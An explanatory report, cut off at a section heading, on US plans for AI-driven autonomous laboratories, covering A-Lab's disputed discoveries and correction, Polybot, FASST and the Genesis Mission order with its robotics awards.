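# US government plans for AI-driven autonomous laboratories, including the Genesis Mission

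## How an autonomous laboratory works, and why the Energy Department wanted them

In an autonomous, or self-driving, laboratory, software chooses an experiment, machines carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. Researchers have built these laboratories mostly for chemistry, materials science and biology, where answering one question can take thousands of similar tests. In the United States, much of the public money for them comes through the Department of Energy (DOE), whose laboratories built two of the early examples, A-Lab and Polybot. Since late 2025 the main channel has been the Genesis Mission, a DOE-led federal programme to speed up science with AI. An executive order created the programme on November 24, 2025, according to the DOE's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026).

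DOE manages the country's nuclear weapons stockpile as well as its energy research, and it is a major funder of physical science. Much of its research takes place at 17 national laboratories, including Argonne near Chicago, Lawrence Berkeley in California, Brookhaven in New York and Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Together the laboratories employ over 50,000 people, according to Argonne. They also run user facilities, shared instruments that are open to outside scientists and that few universities could afford alone. These include particle accelerators, supercomputers, and light sources that produce very bright X-rays for studying the structure of matter. The *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), a U.S. Senate bill on DOE's AI research, puts the number of user facilities at 34.

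### The closed loop

An autonomous laboratory works in a closed loop, choosing experiments, running them, measuring the results and updating its plans without a person deciding each step. Suppose a team wants a plastic film that conducts electricity as well as possible, and three settings matter: the coating machine's temperature, the speed at which it spreads the ink, and the share of one solvent in the ink.

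1. The team sets a goal that software can score, here the highest conductivity, along with limits such as the hottest temperature the equipment can bear.
2. A statistical model proposes an experiment, meaning one combination of temperature, speed and solvent.
3. Robots run it. One machine mixes the ink, an arm carries a glass plate to the coater, and a heater dries the film.
4. An instrument measures the film's thickness and electrical resistance.
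5. Software interprets the readings. It turns them into a conductivity figure and checks that the film is intact.
6. The model takes in the new figure, revises its predictions for all the combinations still untested, and proposes the next one.

People still choose the goal and the settings, keep the machines stocked and working, and judge the value of the final result. The fifth step deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because some results are hard to interpret. Conductivity is easy to compute, but identifying the compound a reaction has produced can take an expert's judgement, and any mistake goes straight into the model used to plan later experiments.

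DOE's laboratories wanted autonomous systems that form and test hypotheses, a more ambitious goal than searching for good recipes. *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security* (Carter, Feddema and colleagues, 2023) took its definition of autonomous discovery from a 2009 paper by Ross King and others on a robot called Adam. Adam formed hypotheses about what particular yeast genes do, devised and ran experiments to test them, interpreted the results and started again. The film-making loop above involves no hypothesis, so it could find an excellent film without anyone learning why the film is excellent.

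### Automation and autonomy

An autonomous laboratory uses software to choose the next experiments based on earlier results, whereas an automated one follows a fixed script. A robot that coats a thousand films in a preset order is only automated. It becomes part of an autonomous laboratory if software uses Monday's results to choose which films it coats on Tuesday.

DOE already had a good deal of automation. Carter and colleagues noted that robots at its large instruments were loading and processing samples, mainly so that the instruments could handle more of them. Automation takes over manual work from laboratory staff, such as pipetting or changing samples, while autonomy also takes over the choice of the next experiment, which is a large part of what experimental scientists have traditionally been trusted to do.

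### How the software chooses

If each of the three settings in the invented example has ten levels, there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations. Testing them all at 20 films a day takes 50 days. A fourth setting with ten levels would raise that to 500 days, so faster robots alone are soon not enough.

The usual way round this is Bayesian optimisation. It has two parts. The first is a model that gives, for every untested combination, a predicted result and a margin of uncertainty. It starts from the assumption that similar settings tend to give similar results, so each test sharpens the predictions nearby and barely affects those far away. ("Bayesian" refers to this habit of starting with an assumption and revising it as data arrive.) The second part is a rule for picking the next test. One common rule gives each combination *x* the score

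score(*x*) = μ(*x*) + κσ(*x*)

where μ is the predicted result, σ is the uncertainty, and κ is a number that sets how much the uncertainty counts. The software runs the combination with the highest score.

For example, one candidate might be close to the best film so far, with a predicted conductivity of 70 and an uncertainty of 5. Another might be in a region the robots have hardly tested, with a prediction of 60 and an uncertainty of 20. When κ is 1, the candidates score 75 and 80, so the software chooses the second. Lowering κ to 0.5 changes the scores to 72.5 and 70, so it chooses the first instead.

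On the first day, the laboratory might test 20 films spread across the whole range. If all eight films made at the four highest temperatures crack, the model will predict poor results for nearly all of the 400 combinations, out of 1,000, that use those temperatures, and the laboratory will run few more tests there. Over the next few days, it will mostly test combinations close to those that look promising. If the team stops after 100 films, the work will have taken five days instead of 50, with 900 combinations left untested. How much time a real laboratory saves depends on how smoothly results change as the settings change.

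The same assumption of smoothness can lead the method to a poor answer. Suppose the best films come from eight neighbouring combinations, surrounded by many that give decent films and vary only gradually in quality. A random first batch of 20 films would miss all eight about 85% of the time. With data only from the surrounding combinations, the model may assign low uncertainty to those eight as well, and the search may never test them. A higher κ makes this less likely but requires more experiments. Noise can also mislead the search, because a reading that is high by chance draws later tests towards that combination. The software optimises only for the goal it is given, so if nobody specified durability, it would count a film that conducts very well but flakes off within a week as a success.

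### What the laboratories asked for

Federal interest in such laboratories predates ChatGPT. Between July and October 2019, more than 1,000 scientists and engineers attended four meetings on AI in research hosted by Argonne, Oak Ridge and Berkeley. *AI for Science* (Stevens, Nichols and Yelick, 2020) sets out the results. In 2020, a DOE advisory committee also recommended a major programme in AI for science, according to Department of Energy slides (2023).

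In 2020, AI models were beginning to suggest candidate materials by the million, far more than anyone could make and test by hand. Stevens and colleagues therefore wanted robotic lines for synthesis and testing that could adapt as results came in. They expected such laboratories to speed up discovery by orders of magnitude, and suggested that machine learning could cut the time to find a new class of battery material from 14 years to under five. Both were projections, and the group said that nobody had yet achieved fully autonomous experiments.

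They named many obstacles. Models had to incorporate some knowledge of physical laws, instruments needed computing power nearby to analyse data during a run, and measurements from different machines had to be compatible. Much of the existing data was hard to find or reuse. Trust was also a concern, because a model might make the right choice based on a coincidence in its training data.

The 2020 text is inconsistent about the role of scientists. Its summary called for a move from experiments with a human in the loop to design and discovery driven by AI, but its chapter on chemistry and materials said autonomous experiments would still need expert scientists in the loop to be viable. In another passage, scientists would describe high-level goals, the available building blocks and rough costs, and an AI system would work out the detailed plan and adapt it as results arrived.

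The laboratories pressed their case more urgently in their 2023 report, which drew on a second round of workshops, held in 2022, and gave a whole chapter to AI and robotics for autonomous discovery. In the report, Carter and colleagues treated human decision-making as the bottleneck. Their best example was an upgrade to the Advanced Photon Source, Argonne's X-ray light source, which was expected to make its beams up to 500 times brighter. Measurements that had taken days or weeks would yield at least as much data in minutes or hours. Waiting for a person to decide what to do with the data would then be the slowest part of the experiment.

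They also argued that robotics was the only practical way to explore the huge number of possible designs. To engineer bacteria that make more threonine, an amino acid, researchers may have to adjust at least ten genes. A single protein about 100 units long has 20<sup>100</sup> possible variants, and they put the total number of possible designs above 10<sup>160</sup>. Laboratories in which people direct every step cannot manage even 100,000 experiments, they wrote.

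The numbers don't fully support that conclusion, because robots won't test a meaningful fraction of 10<sup>160</sup> designs either. Robots can supply more data, but nearly all of the saving has to come from a model that chooses well, and the model is the part of the system most exposed to the failures described above. The committee behind the 2023 report consisted of managers at six national laboratories that stood to receive the money.

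Reproducibility was a separate argument for automation. More than 70 per cent of researchers in a 2016 survey had failed to reproduce another scientist's results, and Carter and colleagues blamed this partly on vague methods and missing calibration records. A robot needs exact instructions, so another laboratory can in principle repeat its work. This argument seems stronger than the one from numbers, since it holds even if the software chooses experiments badly.

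The 2023 list of obstacles reads like the complaints of people who had tried to build such systems:

- Manufacturers sold closed systems that would not work with one another. The authors compared the situation to computing in the 1960s and 1970s, when each machine had its own languages and operating system.
- Scientists wrote their protocols for colleagues, who could fill in the unstated parts from experience. A robot cannot guess how to rinse a sample.
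- Much experimental data, in biology especially, sat in complicated spreadsheets with the conditions of each experiment recorded in inconsistent ways.
- Calibration differed from one instrument to the next, as did the noise in the readings.
- Software would have to cope with failed experiments and with happy accidents.

The last of these is the hardest to solve through engineering. Carter and colleagues traced much of the most important innovation in science to anomalies. In the film example, a sample that conducts badly but changes colour in the light would get a low score and no further study, whereas a curious chemist might put other work aside to investigate it.

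To overcome these problems, the authors proposed open standards for laboratory equipment. They also proposed digital twins, which are computer models kept in sync with the real machines so that actions can be tested on the model first. They set three long-term goals: a robot scientist that can design its own protocols, a facility made of connected robotic work cells, and links between DOE's large instruments so that several can be used in the same experiment.

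In the 2023 report, Carter and colleagues expected scientists to have less to do at the bench. Software would take over time-consuming protocol design, and large facilities would need little human help with scheduling and operation. High-throughput experiments at DOE still depended on highly trained staff, some with PhDs, largely because the robotic equipment was so awkward to use. Better equipment would presumably reduce that need. The introduction states, "Many of today's entry-level research functions may be eliminated". That prediction covers the whole shift to AI methods, including computer modelling, and gives no number or date. Carter and colleagues asked that ethics guide the remaking of the workforce from the start. Most scientists learn to run experiments through entry-level work, so a laboratory that removes it needs another way to train the experts whom the 2020 publication recommended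 keeping in the loop.

### FASST and the bill that lapsed

In 2024 DOE tried to turn these ideas into a large programme, Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology (FASST). Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk announced it on May 7, asking his audience to imagine a ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry", according to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* (2024). Robots were a smaller part of FASST, which centred on foundation models, large AI models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks.

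Rick Stevens of Argonne, who had helped lead both earlier reports, was one of FASST's architects. He estimated that DOE would need about 2,000 more staff, according to AIP's *'AI for Science' Initiative at DOE Gains Traction* (2024). The jobs he itemised were in developing and evaluating models, with around 100 people for each model.

DOE's funding never matched its plan. The department requested $455 million for AI projects in fiscal year 2025, 53 per cent more than it had spent in 2023, but AIP reported that the executive order then in force let it pursue FASST's aims only with existing funds. Anything larger depended on Congress, Dabbs reported in *DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research* (2024). In July 2024, Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski had introduced the Department of Energy AI Act, which would authorise $2.4 billion a year for five years, according to Utility Dive.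 The version that came out of committee listed "cloud labs and self-driving labs" as one of seven kinds of shared resource for DOE to support, and directed DOE to hire and train at least 500 new researchers.

The bill reached the Senate calendar on November 21, 2024, but FastDemocracy's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) lists no vote on it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The Department of Energy was still collecting opinions on the programme weeks earlier, when its *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI for Science* (2024) reopened the public comment period on December 13.

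## The first national-laboratory results: A-Lab and Polybot

By the time the FASST bill lapsed, two DOE laboratories were already running closed-loop systems, funded largely from ordinary research budgets. A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley, makes inorganic powders, and Polybot, at Argonne, makes plastic films that conduct electricity. The A-Lab team reported dozens of new materials in its first paper, but outside chemists soon argued that it had made no new ones.

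### How A-Lab makes a compound

The A-Lab project began in 2020, according to Berkeley Lab's *Meet the Autonomous Lab of the Future* (2023). Staff scientist Yan Zeng and ten students and postdocs started building in earnest in early 2022. The laboratory opened in February 2023 with three robot arms, eight furnaces and about 200 starting powders in 600 square feet. Powders are harder to handle automatically than liquids, which pumps and valves can dispense. Gerbrand Ceder, who leads A-Lab, thought powders were worth the extra difficulty because they allow a wider range of materials, in quantities large enough to use.

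A-Lab makes each compound in five steps:

1. **Target.** Researchers pick a compound from the Materials Project, a Berkeley Lab database of known and predicted materials. For the first paper they wanted compounds that calculations predicted to be stable but that had no entry in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, the standard catalogue of known crystals.
2. **Recipe.** Models trained on published papers find similar compounds that chemists have already made and suggest starting powders. Another model predicts the furnace temperature. The software can draw on about 100,000 recipes from five million papers, according to Popular Science's *Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab*.
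3. **Synthesis.** Robot arms weigh and mix the powders, then load and unload the furnaces.
4. **Identification.** An instrument fires X-rays at the product. The regular layers of atoms in a crystal reflect them strongly only at certain angles, which gives a pattern of peaks. Software compares the pattern with computed ones and estimates how much of each compound the powder contains.
5. **Revision.** If too little of the target has formed, the software uses the failure to propose another recipe.

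The A-Lab paper appeared in *Nature* on November 29, 2023. Berkeley Lab announced the same day that A-Lab had attempted 58 new compounds in 17 days of independent operation and made 41 of them, a success rate of 71 per cent. A human researcher might need months to make one such compound.

A-Lab ran more slowly than Berkeley Lab had suggested in its publicity. In April 2023 the laboratory said A-Lab could process 100 to 200 samples a day, 50 to 100 times as many as a person, which implies that a person processes about two. During the 17-day run, A-Lab performed 21 experiments a day, according to Chemistry World (2024). That is about ten times a person's output by the same measure.

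### Why diffraction can mistake an old compound for a new one

Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, objected to the paper soon after it came out. Leslie Schoop of Princeton then joined him for a full analysis, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, March 2024). They admired the robotics and recipe planning but concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

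Their main argument concerns order and disorder in crystals, whose atoms occupy a repeating grid of positions. A crystal of magnesium, nickel and oxygen is ordered if each metal has its own set of positions, and disordered if the two metals share the same positions at random. Disorder is common in real materials but hard to calculate, and the Materials Project contained no disordered compounds. It could therefore list the ordered version of a substance as an unmade material when chemists had known the disordered version for decades.

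An ordered crystal often gives extra peaks, so diffraction can sometimes distinguish it from a disordered one. One of A-Lab's claimed successes was Mg<sub>3</sub>NiO<sub>4</sub> with the metals in order. Leeman and colleagues pointed out that the measured pattern lacked the peaks that ordering would produce. It looked like the pattern of an ordinary mixed crystal of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have long studied. The size of the repeating unit supports their reading, at 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide, 4.172 in nickel oxide and 4.203 in A-Lab's sample. The sample's value is about a quarter of the way from magnesium oxide to nickel oxide, as it should be for a random mixture of three parts magnesium to one part nickel.

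In other cases, X-ray diffraction cannot show whether A-Lab made a new ordered compound or a known disordered one. Five of the claimed compounds were oxides of lead, antimony and one other metal, and the disordered form of each was already known from work in the 1980s. When the other metal is tin, X-rays can barely distinguish it from antimony, so the ordered and disordered forms give almost identical patterns. A mixture of the known disordered compound and some tin oxide fit A-Lab's measurement well enough.

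Leeman and colleagues counted 36 full successes in the paper and found at least one of four errors in 35 of them:

| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| No evidence for the predicted order, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| The fitted model matches the measured pattern very poorly | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| Correct identification, but of a compound already reported | 3 |

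They did not have the raw data, so they reconstructed the patterns from published graphs, and they said their own fits could be improved. This weakens some of the alternatives they proposed, but hardly affects the general point about disorder, which follows from what the database left out.

They also criticised A-Lab's software for looking for signs of the target compound. They argued that a chemist claiming a new compound should first try to explain the pattern with known ones, including leftover ingredients. Chemical societies also usually expect a separate measurement of which elements a new material contains. Palgrave told Chemistry World that the automated fitting was of "completely novice human level". Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, thought the approach deserved high-level publication but said that a knowledgeable human would have to check the results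 until software could handle mixed positions.

Ceder had replied to Palgrave's first criticisms in December 2023. He maintained that A-Lab had made the compounds, but had "no doubt" that a person could analyse the patterns better. He wrote that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do by itself. That defends the experiment as a test of automation, but establishing whether a material exists requires the better analysis.

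### What the 2026 correction changed

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues corrected the paper in *Nature* in 2026, more than two years after the 17-day run. In the *Author Correction*, they acknowledged that readers could misinterpret their claims of novelty. They had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science".

They also reanalyzed the diffraction patterns by hand and concluded that the platform had been right about 36 of 40 reported successes, and that diffraction alone could not settle the other four. Reviewers assessed this re-analysis. The authors removed Zn<sub>2</sub>Cr<sub>3</sub>FeO<sub>8</sub>, which they had included in the training data by mistake.

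The various totals fit together as follows:

| Count | Targets | Made |
|---|---|---|
| Original claim for the 17-day run | 58 | 41 |
| Original claim including two compounds made with human help | 58 | 43 |
| 17-day run without Zn<sub>2</sub>Cr<sub>3</sub>FeO<sub>8</sub> | 57 | 40 |
| 17-day run without the four inconclusive compounds either | 57 | 36 |

The corrected success rate is therefore 63 per cent. The critique also uses the number 36, but for a different set of compounds. Leeman and colleagues started from the 43 compounds and set aside seven in which the target made up less than half of the product. Their 36 include the two compounds made with human help and Zn<sub>2</sub>Cr<sub>3</sub>FeO<sub>8</sub>, which the A-Lab team later deleted. The correction should not be read as clearing the 36 compounds that the critics examined.

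In the correction, Szymanski and colleagues largely concede the critics' point about novelty, but they still stand by their identification of 36 compounds, while the critics thought the software had misclassified the large majority. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as a correct identification, since a powder can have the intended composition and nearly the intended structure and still be a known disordered material. A case like the tin compound, where the patterns hardly differ, can't be resolved by rereading them and requires another kind of measurement.

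The correction also leaves open whether the software can work unsupervised. By the A-Lab team's own figures, the software was right nine times in ten, but experts had to work by hand to establish that. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between carrying out the intended experiment, learning from the result, and keeping a record that supports the final claim. The argument over A-Lab was mostly about the record. The word "novel" has been hard to retract. *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning*, a review from October 2026, gives the corrected 36 out of 57 but still calls the compounds novel.

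### A-Lab's later work

Ceder's group had meanwhile written new software for reading diffraction patterns, which Fei, McDermott and colleagues (2025) describe in *Dara*. The program starts from known crystal structures containing the sample's elements. It combines them one compound at a time, usually up to five, as long as the fit improves, and ranks every combination that explains the pattern well. If a mixture of two familiar compounds fits as well as the hoped-for new compound, the user sees both explanations and can choose between them or order another measurement. This meets one of the critics' main demands. Fei and colleagues also warned that a wrong reading may do more harm when AI software, rather than a human expert, plans the next experiment.

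The group's next laboratory handles materials that air would spoil, so its robots work inside a sealed glovebox filled with nitrogen. Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* that the system made 352 samples between November 3 and December 26, 2025, in a search for solids that conduct lithium ions and could serve in future batteries. People designed the first 77 samples and 12 later ones, and AI agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5 language model proposed the other 263.

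One agent looked for odd results, suggested a cause and designed a follow-up experiment. Another looked for patterns across many samples and applied them to untried compositions, later using a shortlist from Bayesian optimisation. This is closer than a plain search for good recipes to the hypothesis-testing that DOE's laboratories had asked for. For instance, a scandium compound made at 450°C conducted poorly, and its diffraction pattern suggested that the ingredients had not fully reacted. The first agent raised the temperature in stages to 550°C and slightly adjusted the proportions, and conductivity rose from 0.046 to 0.144 millisiemens per centimetre.

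A sample counted as a success if it conducted well and consisted mostly of the intended crystal structure. The agents had one success in their first 75 samples (1.33 per cent) and four in their last 75 (5.33 per cent), too few to say much about how fast they learn. None of the 77 samples that people designed succeeded, but some were random compositions and others were made to test the equipment, so they are a poor benchmark for human skill.

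The problem with atomic order came up again, as the agents often explained differences in conductivity by the ordering of metal atoms, and the laboratory had no instrument that could check. Fei and colleagues want more kinds of measurement, and agents that can judge their own uncertainty and defer to people when it is high. A person still sealed each X-ray sample under plastic film before it left the glovebox. The researchers wrote that full automation was feasible, but that cost, robustness and flexibility favoured keeping some manual steps.

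### Polybot's conductive films

Polybot has a simpler measurement problem because a probe can directly measure conductivity, its main goal. Its task is much like the invented film example in the previous section. Wang, Kim and colleagues (*Autonomous platform for solution processing of electronic polymers*, 2025) used it to improve films of PEDOT:PSS, a commercially available conducting plastic whose performance depends heavily on how it is processed.

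The system varied seven things: the type and amount of additive in the solution, the speed and temperature of coating, and the solvent, speed and temperature of a later rinse. The team set the range and step size for each based on earlier studies and the machines' limits, which gave 933,120 possible combinations. A robot took about 15 minutes to mix, coat, treat and measure one film, so it could make around 100 a day. Trying every combination would have taken more than 25 years.

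Polybot tested 75 combinations, or about one in 12,000. The first 30 were spread evenly across the possibilities, and the software chose the other 45. The team wanted films with high conductivity and few defects, and measured defects by how completely the film covered its plate. For each new experiment, the software ranked the untested combinations by their predicted improvement in conductivity. It then worked down the list, and was more likely to accept a combination if it also predicted good coverage. The team designed the selection this way partly to keep the search from getting stuck in one promising region.

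To reduce the effect of noise, Polybot made each film two to four times, took eight electrical readings per film, and used statistical tests to discard unreliable results.

The best-known figures from the project are a conductivity above 4,500 siemens per centimetre and 100 per cent coverage. Both come from a larger film of 100 square centimetres, which the researchers made afterwards by adapting one of Polybot's three best recipes. They coated it on glass instead of silicon and rinsed it twice more to remove insulating material, so the figures reflect human work as well as the robot's search. Wang and colleagues conceded that the conductivity "may not be groundbreaking", since it only matched the best existing films, but they considered the system's efficiency in finding the recipe substantial.

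Argonne National Laboratory's *Self-driving lab transforms materials discovery* says there were far too many combinations for people to test. A patient chemist could, however, have made Polybot's 75 films by hand. The data also showed that a common additive, DMSO, was damaging the films, and a test on the larger coating equipment confirmed this. The researchers worked outside Polybot's loop to find out why the good films conducted well, using electron microscopes and taking X-ray measurements at Brookhaven.

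Argonne has since moved from processing a known plastic to designing new ones. Its *AI-powered autonomous electronic polymer synthesis* describes a closed loop that Polybot ran to find polymers that take on chosen colours. Another Argonne-led project used an AI "adviser" in the robotic design of plastics that carry both ions and electrons. Thinner fibres and wider gaps between the material's layers improved performance, according to Argonne's *Argonne-led AI "Adviser" Accelerates Robotic Design of Advanced Electronic Materials*. Plans for Polybot include better interfaces between people and machines, and shared polymer datasets, according to the conference abstract *Advancing Polymer Innovation with Polybot*.

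### What people do at A-Lab now

By June 2026, A-Lab was running overnight with nobody in the room. When a rack jams, a sample spills or a powder runs out, the robots often cannot recover by themselves, and a graduate student gets an e-mail and a Slack message. The student can log in remotely, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the fault (Sisson, 2026, *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*).

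A-Lab now iterates roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to the same article. Sisson gives this estimate without naming a source. Berkeley Lab's 2023 figure measured something different, the number of samples processed per day. Ceder distinguished the two that year, saying that the important thing was to iterate rapidly, not to work in parallel. A hundredfold gain in iteration speed is hard to reconcile with the glovebox system, where one heating cycle takes 21 hours on average, because a person using the same furnace would wait just as long. The robots save time by heating up to 12 samples at once, working at night and starting the next round promptly.

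People still refine the machines and decide which questions the laboratory pursues, while an AI agent interprets results and proposes the next round of experiments. Early on, Ceder's team had to improvise by attaching a fake finger to one instrument so that the robots could press its start button. In 2023 Berkeley Lab expected round-the-clock robots to give researchers more time to design experiments. The robots may well have done so, but they have also required graduate students to be on call.

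## The Genesis Mission order and its plan for robotic laboratories

In 2025, while A-Lab and Polybot were still research projects, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology and the White House both proposed automated laboratories as national infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025) describes the commission as an independent body in the legislative branch. The commission announced its final report on April 8, according to the National Law Review, and the White House published its AI Action Plan in July.

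The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology wanted Congress to authorise a network of "cloud labs" under the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research. Hujber, writing for the innovation-policy group SSTI, quotes the Commission's definition of cloud labs as physical laboratories with automation that scientists can program and control remotely to run biological experiments. Under the plan in the Commission's *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*, NSF would first survey existing facilities, then pay for at least two new laboratories, and later for at least three more. The Commission mainly wanted data, because AI models for biology need large amounts of high-quality measurements and few research groups can afford the robots or the specialised staff who keep them running.

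The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) covers more fields, recommending that NSF, DOE and the National Institute of Standards and Technology invest in automated laboratories for engineering, materials science, chemistry, biology and neuroscience. Companies, agencies or research institutions could build the laboratories in coordination with DOE's national laboratories. Much like DOE's 2020 report, the plan argues that AI predictions are of little use unless scientists can also run many more experiments. The recommendation doesn't specify a budget or how many laboratories to build.

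The two proposals also differ in how much they would leave to software. A scientist could choose every experiment in the Commission's cloud laboratories, so the laboratories would be automated but not autonomous. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) describes the White House's version as facilities that can run both remotely and autonomously. NSF has since presented its programmable cloud laboratories as carrying out both recommendations.

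The Action Plan's introduction promises that AI will complement Americans' work and not replace it. The plan later recommends funding rapid retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI, and running pilot projects to address changing skill requirements in entry-level roles. Neither passage is specifically about scientists, but DOE's laboratories predicted in 2023 that many entry-level research functions might disappear.

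### What the order sets up

President Trump signed the Genesis Mission order on November 24, 2025. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, carries out the mission within DOE, while the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, provides general leadership and coordinates the other agencies. The order also lets the Secretary delegate daily management to a senior political appointee. Zhang's *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (2025) reports that Darío Gil, DOE's Under Secretary for Science, heads the mission.

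Most of the order concerns the American Science and Security Platform, which DOE must build and operate. It has six parts:

1. Supercomputers and secure cloud computing, for training AI models and running simulations.
2. AI frameworks, including agents that explore possible designs, evaluate experimental results and automate workflows.
3. Computational tools, such as predictive models, simulations and software for improving designs.
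4. Foundation models for particular scientific fields.
5. Secure access to datasets, including companies' data and synthetic data that DOE's computers generate.
6. Experimental and production tools for "autonomous and AI-augmented experimentation and manufacturing in high-impact domains".

Together these parts could form a closed loop on a national scale, but only the sixth involves physical experiments. Its wording is loose enough that, while A-Lab clearly counts as autonomous, "AI-augmented" could arguably describe a chemist who asks a model for advice and then does all the work by hand. The order does not specify how many laboratories DOE should have or how much their software may decide.

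The order counts its deadlines in days from signing, which gives these dates:

| Due | Days | Task for the Energy Secretary |
|---|---|---|
| January 23, 2026 | 60 | Submit a list of at least 20 science and technology challenges |
| February 22, 2026 | 90 | Identify the computing, storage and networking available to the mission |
| March 24, 2026 | 120 | Choose a first set of data and models, and plan how to add more |
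| July 22, 2026 | 240 | Review federal capabilities for robotic laboratories and production facilities |
| August 21, 2026 | 270 | Seek to demonstrate a first working capability of the Platform on at least one challenge |
| November 24, 2026, then yearly | 365 | Report to the President on progress |

The July deadline requires DOE only to review which federal sites could run AI-directed experiments and what technical and operating standards they would need. For the August deadline, the Secretary need only "seek to" demonstrate something, and only if money is available. DOE could also meet that deadline without robots by picking a challenge that computers alone can address, such as predicting water supplies.

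The order commits no funding, as Zhang reported, and its final section makes all of its plans depend on money from Congress. FASST had faced the same constraint a year earlier.

### What the order leaves out

The order's aims include higher "workforce productivity" and AI agents that automate research workflows. Kratsios is to coordinate competitive fellowships, internships and apprenticeships that place participants at national laboratories, give them access to the Platform and train them to use AI in research. These programs also depend on appropriations. DOE's yearly report must cover student participation and any related training.

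The order does not address how many experimental jobs the mission might create, change or remove, and it provides no retraining for the scientists and technicians already at the laboratories. It also does not require the yearly report to cover jobs. This is probably not an oversight, since Kratsios had signed the Action Plan, which included retraining proposals, four months earlier.

The order's safety provisions mostly protect information. They cover cybersecurity, classified material, export controls, supply chains and the vetting of users. The section on outside partners mentions "AI-directed experiments" once, when addressing who owns the resulting inventions. No clause deals with software that picks a dangerous reaction, or lists the experiments that a person must approve first. The House Science Committee's summary of the Action Plan includes a proposal that federally funded institutions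 adopt screening of DNA and RNA orders. The order has no similar provision, although biotechnology is one of its six priority fields.

DOE must still follow existing safety law when it carries out the order. The July review of operating standards could also cover the safety of experiments, but the order leaves that decision to DOE.

### The first awards

On December 10, 2025, the Department of Energy announced more than $320 million in awards to begin building the Platform. Its release, *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025), groups the awards into four initiatives. The American Science Cloud will host models and data for researchers, and the Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon) will develop AI models that improve themselves. Another 37 awards pay for preparing data and refining models. The fourth initiative is a set of 14 projects in robotics, automated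 laboratories and the autonomous control of large experiments. The release gives no separate funding total for these 14 projects.

Zhang noted that DOE had first opened some of the competitions in 2024, before the order. Part of the money came from the tax and spending law of July 2025, which gave DOE $150 million for AI models in science and engineering, mainly to clean and prepare data. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, traces most of the rest to DOE's regular budget.

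A Department of Energy list covering $87 million of the awards names several robotics projects, though it doesn't mark which entries belong to the 14. Brookhaven will work on humanoid robots for laboratories, and Argonne on robot assistants for scientists. Oak Ridge has a testbed on which several AI agents will run experiments, from the laboratory bench to the supercomputer. Berkeley Lab's entry is a prototype for automatic troubleshooting in a self-driving biomanufacturing laboratory. If it works, a similar system could free A-Lab's graduate students from being on call. According to the list, selection did not commit DOE to paying.

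### OPAL

Four of the entries belong to one project, the Orchestrated Platform for Autonomous Laboratories (OPAL), which joins Argonne, Berkeley, Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in Washington State. OPAL aims to engineer microbes, plants and proteins to make fuels and chemicals and to recover critical minerals. Its researchers call their work cycle "design, build, test and learn". This is the same closed loop, but with the steps carried out at different laboratories.

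Suppose the goal is a microbe that frees rare-earth metals from rock. If the plan works, the search would go roughly like this:

1. Models from Berkeley Lab, which link genes to their functions, suggest which genes to change.
2. AI agents at Argonne design altered proteins and convert the designs into instructions for robots, which make, purify and test the proteins.
3. Robots at PNNL grow the altered microbes and record how they behave, while other instruments identify the proteins the microbes produce.
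4. A further set of agents translates the raw readings into a form that AI can use, and the models propose the next round.

Oak Ridge contributes a similar automated facility for plants. One target is field pennycress, a cover crop that produces useful oils and draws nickel out of the soil.

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) is developing the agents for the fourth step in a linked project called OPAL FAMOUS. Biological data come in many formats, and PNNL's *Decoding the Language of Plants and Microbes Using AI* (2026) presents finding data in the right format as one of the hardest parts of training AI for biology. DOE's laboratories made much the same complaint in 2023.

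The most complete piece of hardware is the Anaerobic Microbial Phenotyping Platform (AMP2), which Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) uses to study microbes that live without oxygen. PNNL worked on it with the company Ginkgo Bioworks, according to IFP. Wright commissioned it in December 2025, and it began operating in January 2026. Its robots prepare samples, carry them between stations and time their incubation. In April 2026 PNNL called this automation only a start towards autonomy and still described the FAMOUS agents in the future tense. OPAL as a whole was therefore further from a closed loop than A-Lab had been in 2023.

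PNNL says that in its first two months, AMP2 identified biological pathways that could improve the recovery of critical minerals. PNNL's account includes no data and no estimate of how long the same work would have taken by hand.

PNNL, one of OPAL's backers, describes AI-driven systems replacing manual cycles of experiments. Douglas Mans, who leads its earth and biological sciences, expects to identify and improve useful microbes in days or weeks instead of years. The Berkeley Lab's *Foundational AI Models to Accelerate Biological Discovery* (2026) goes further and foresees models that eventually control AI agents and autonomously manage whole investigations, a job senior scientists do today.

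### The 26 challenges

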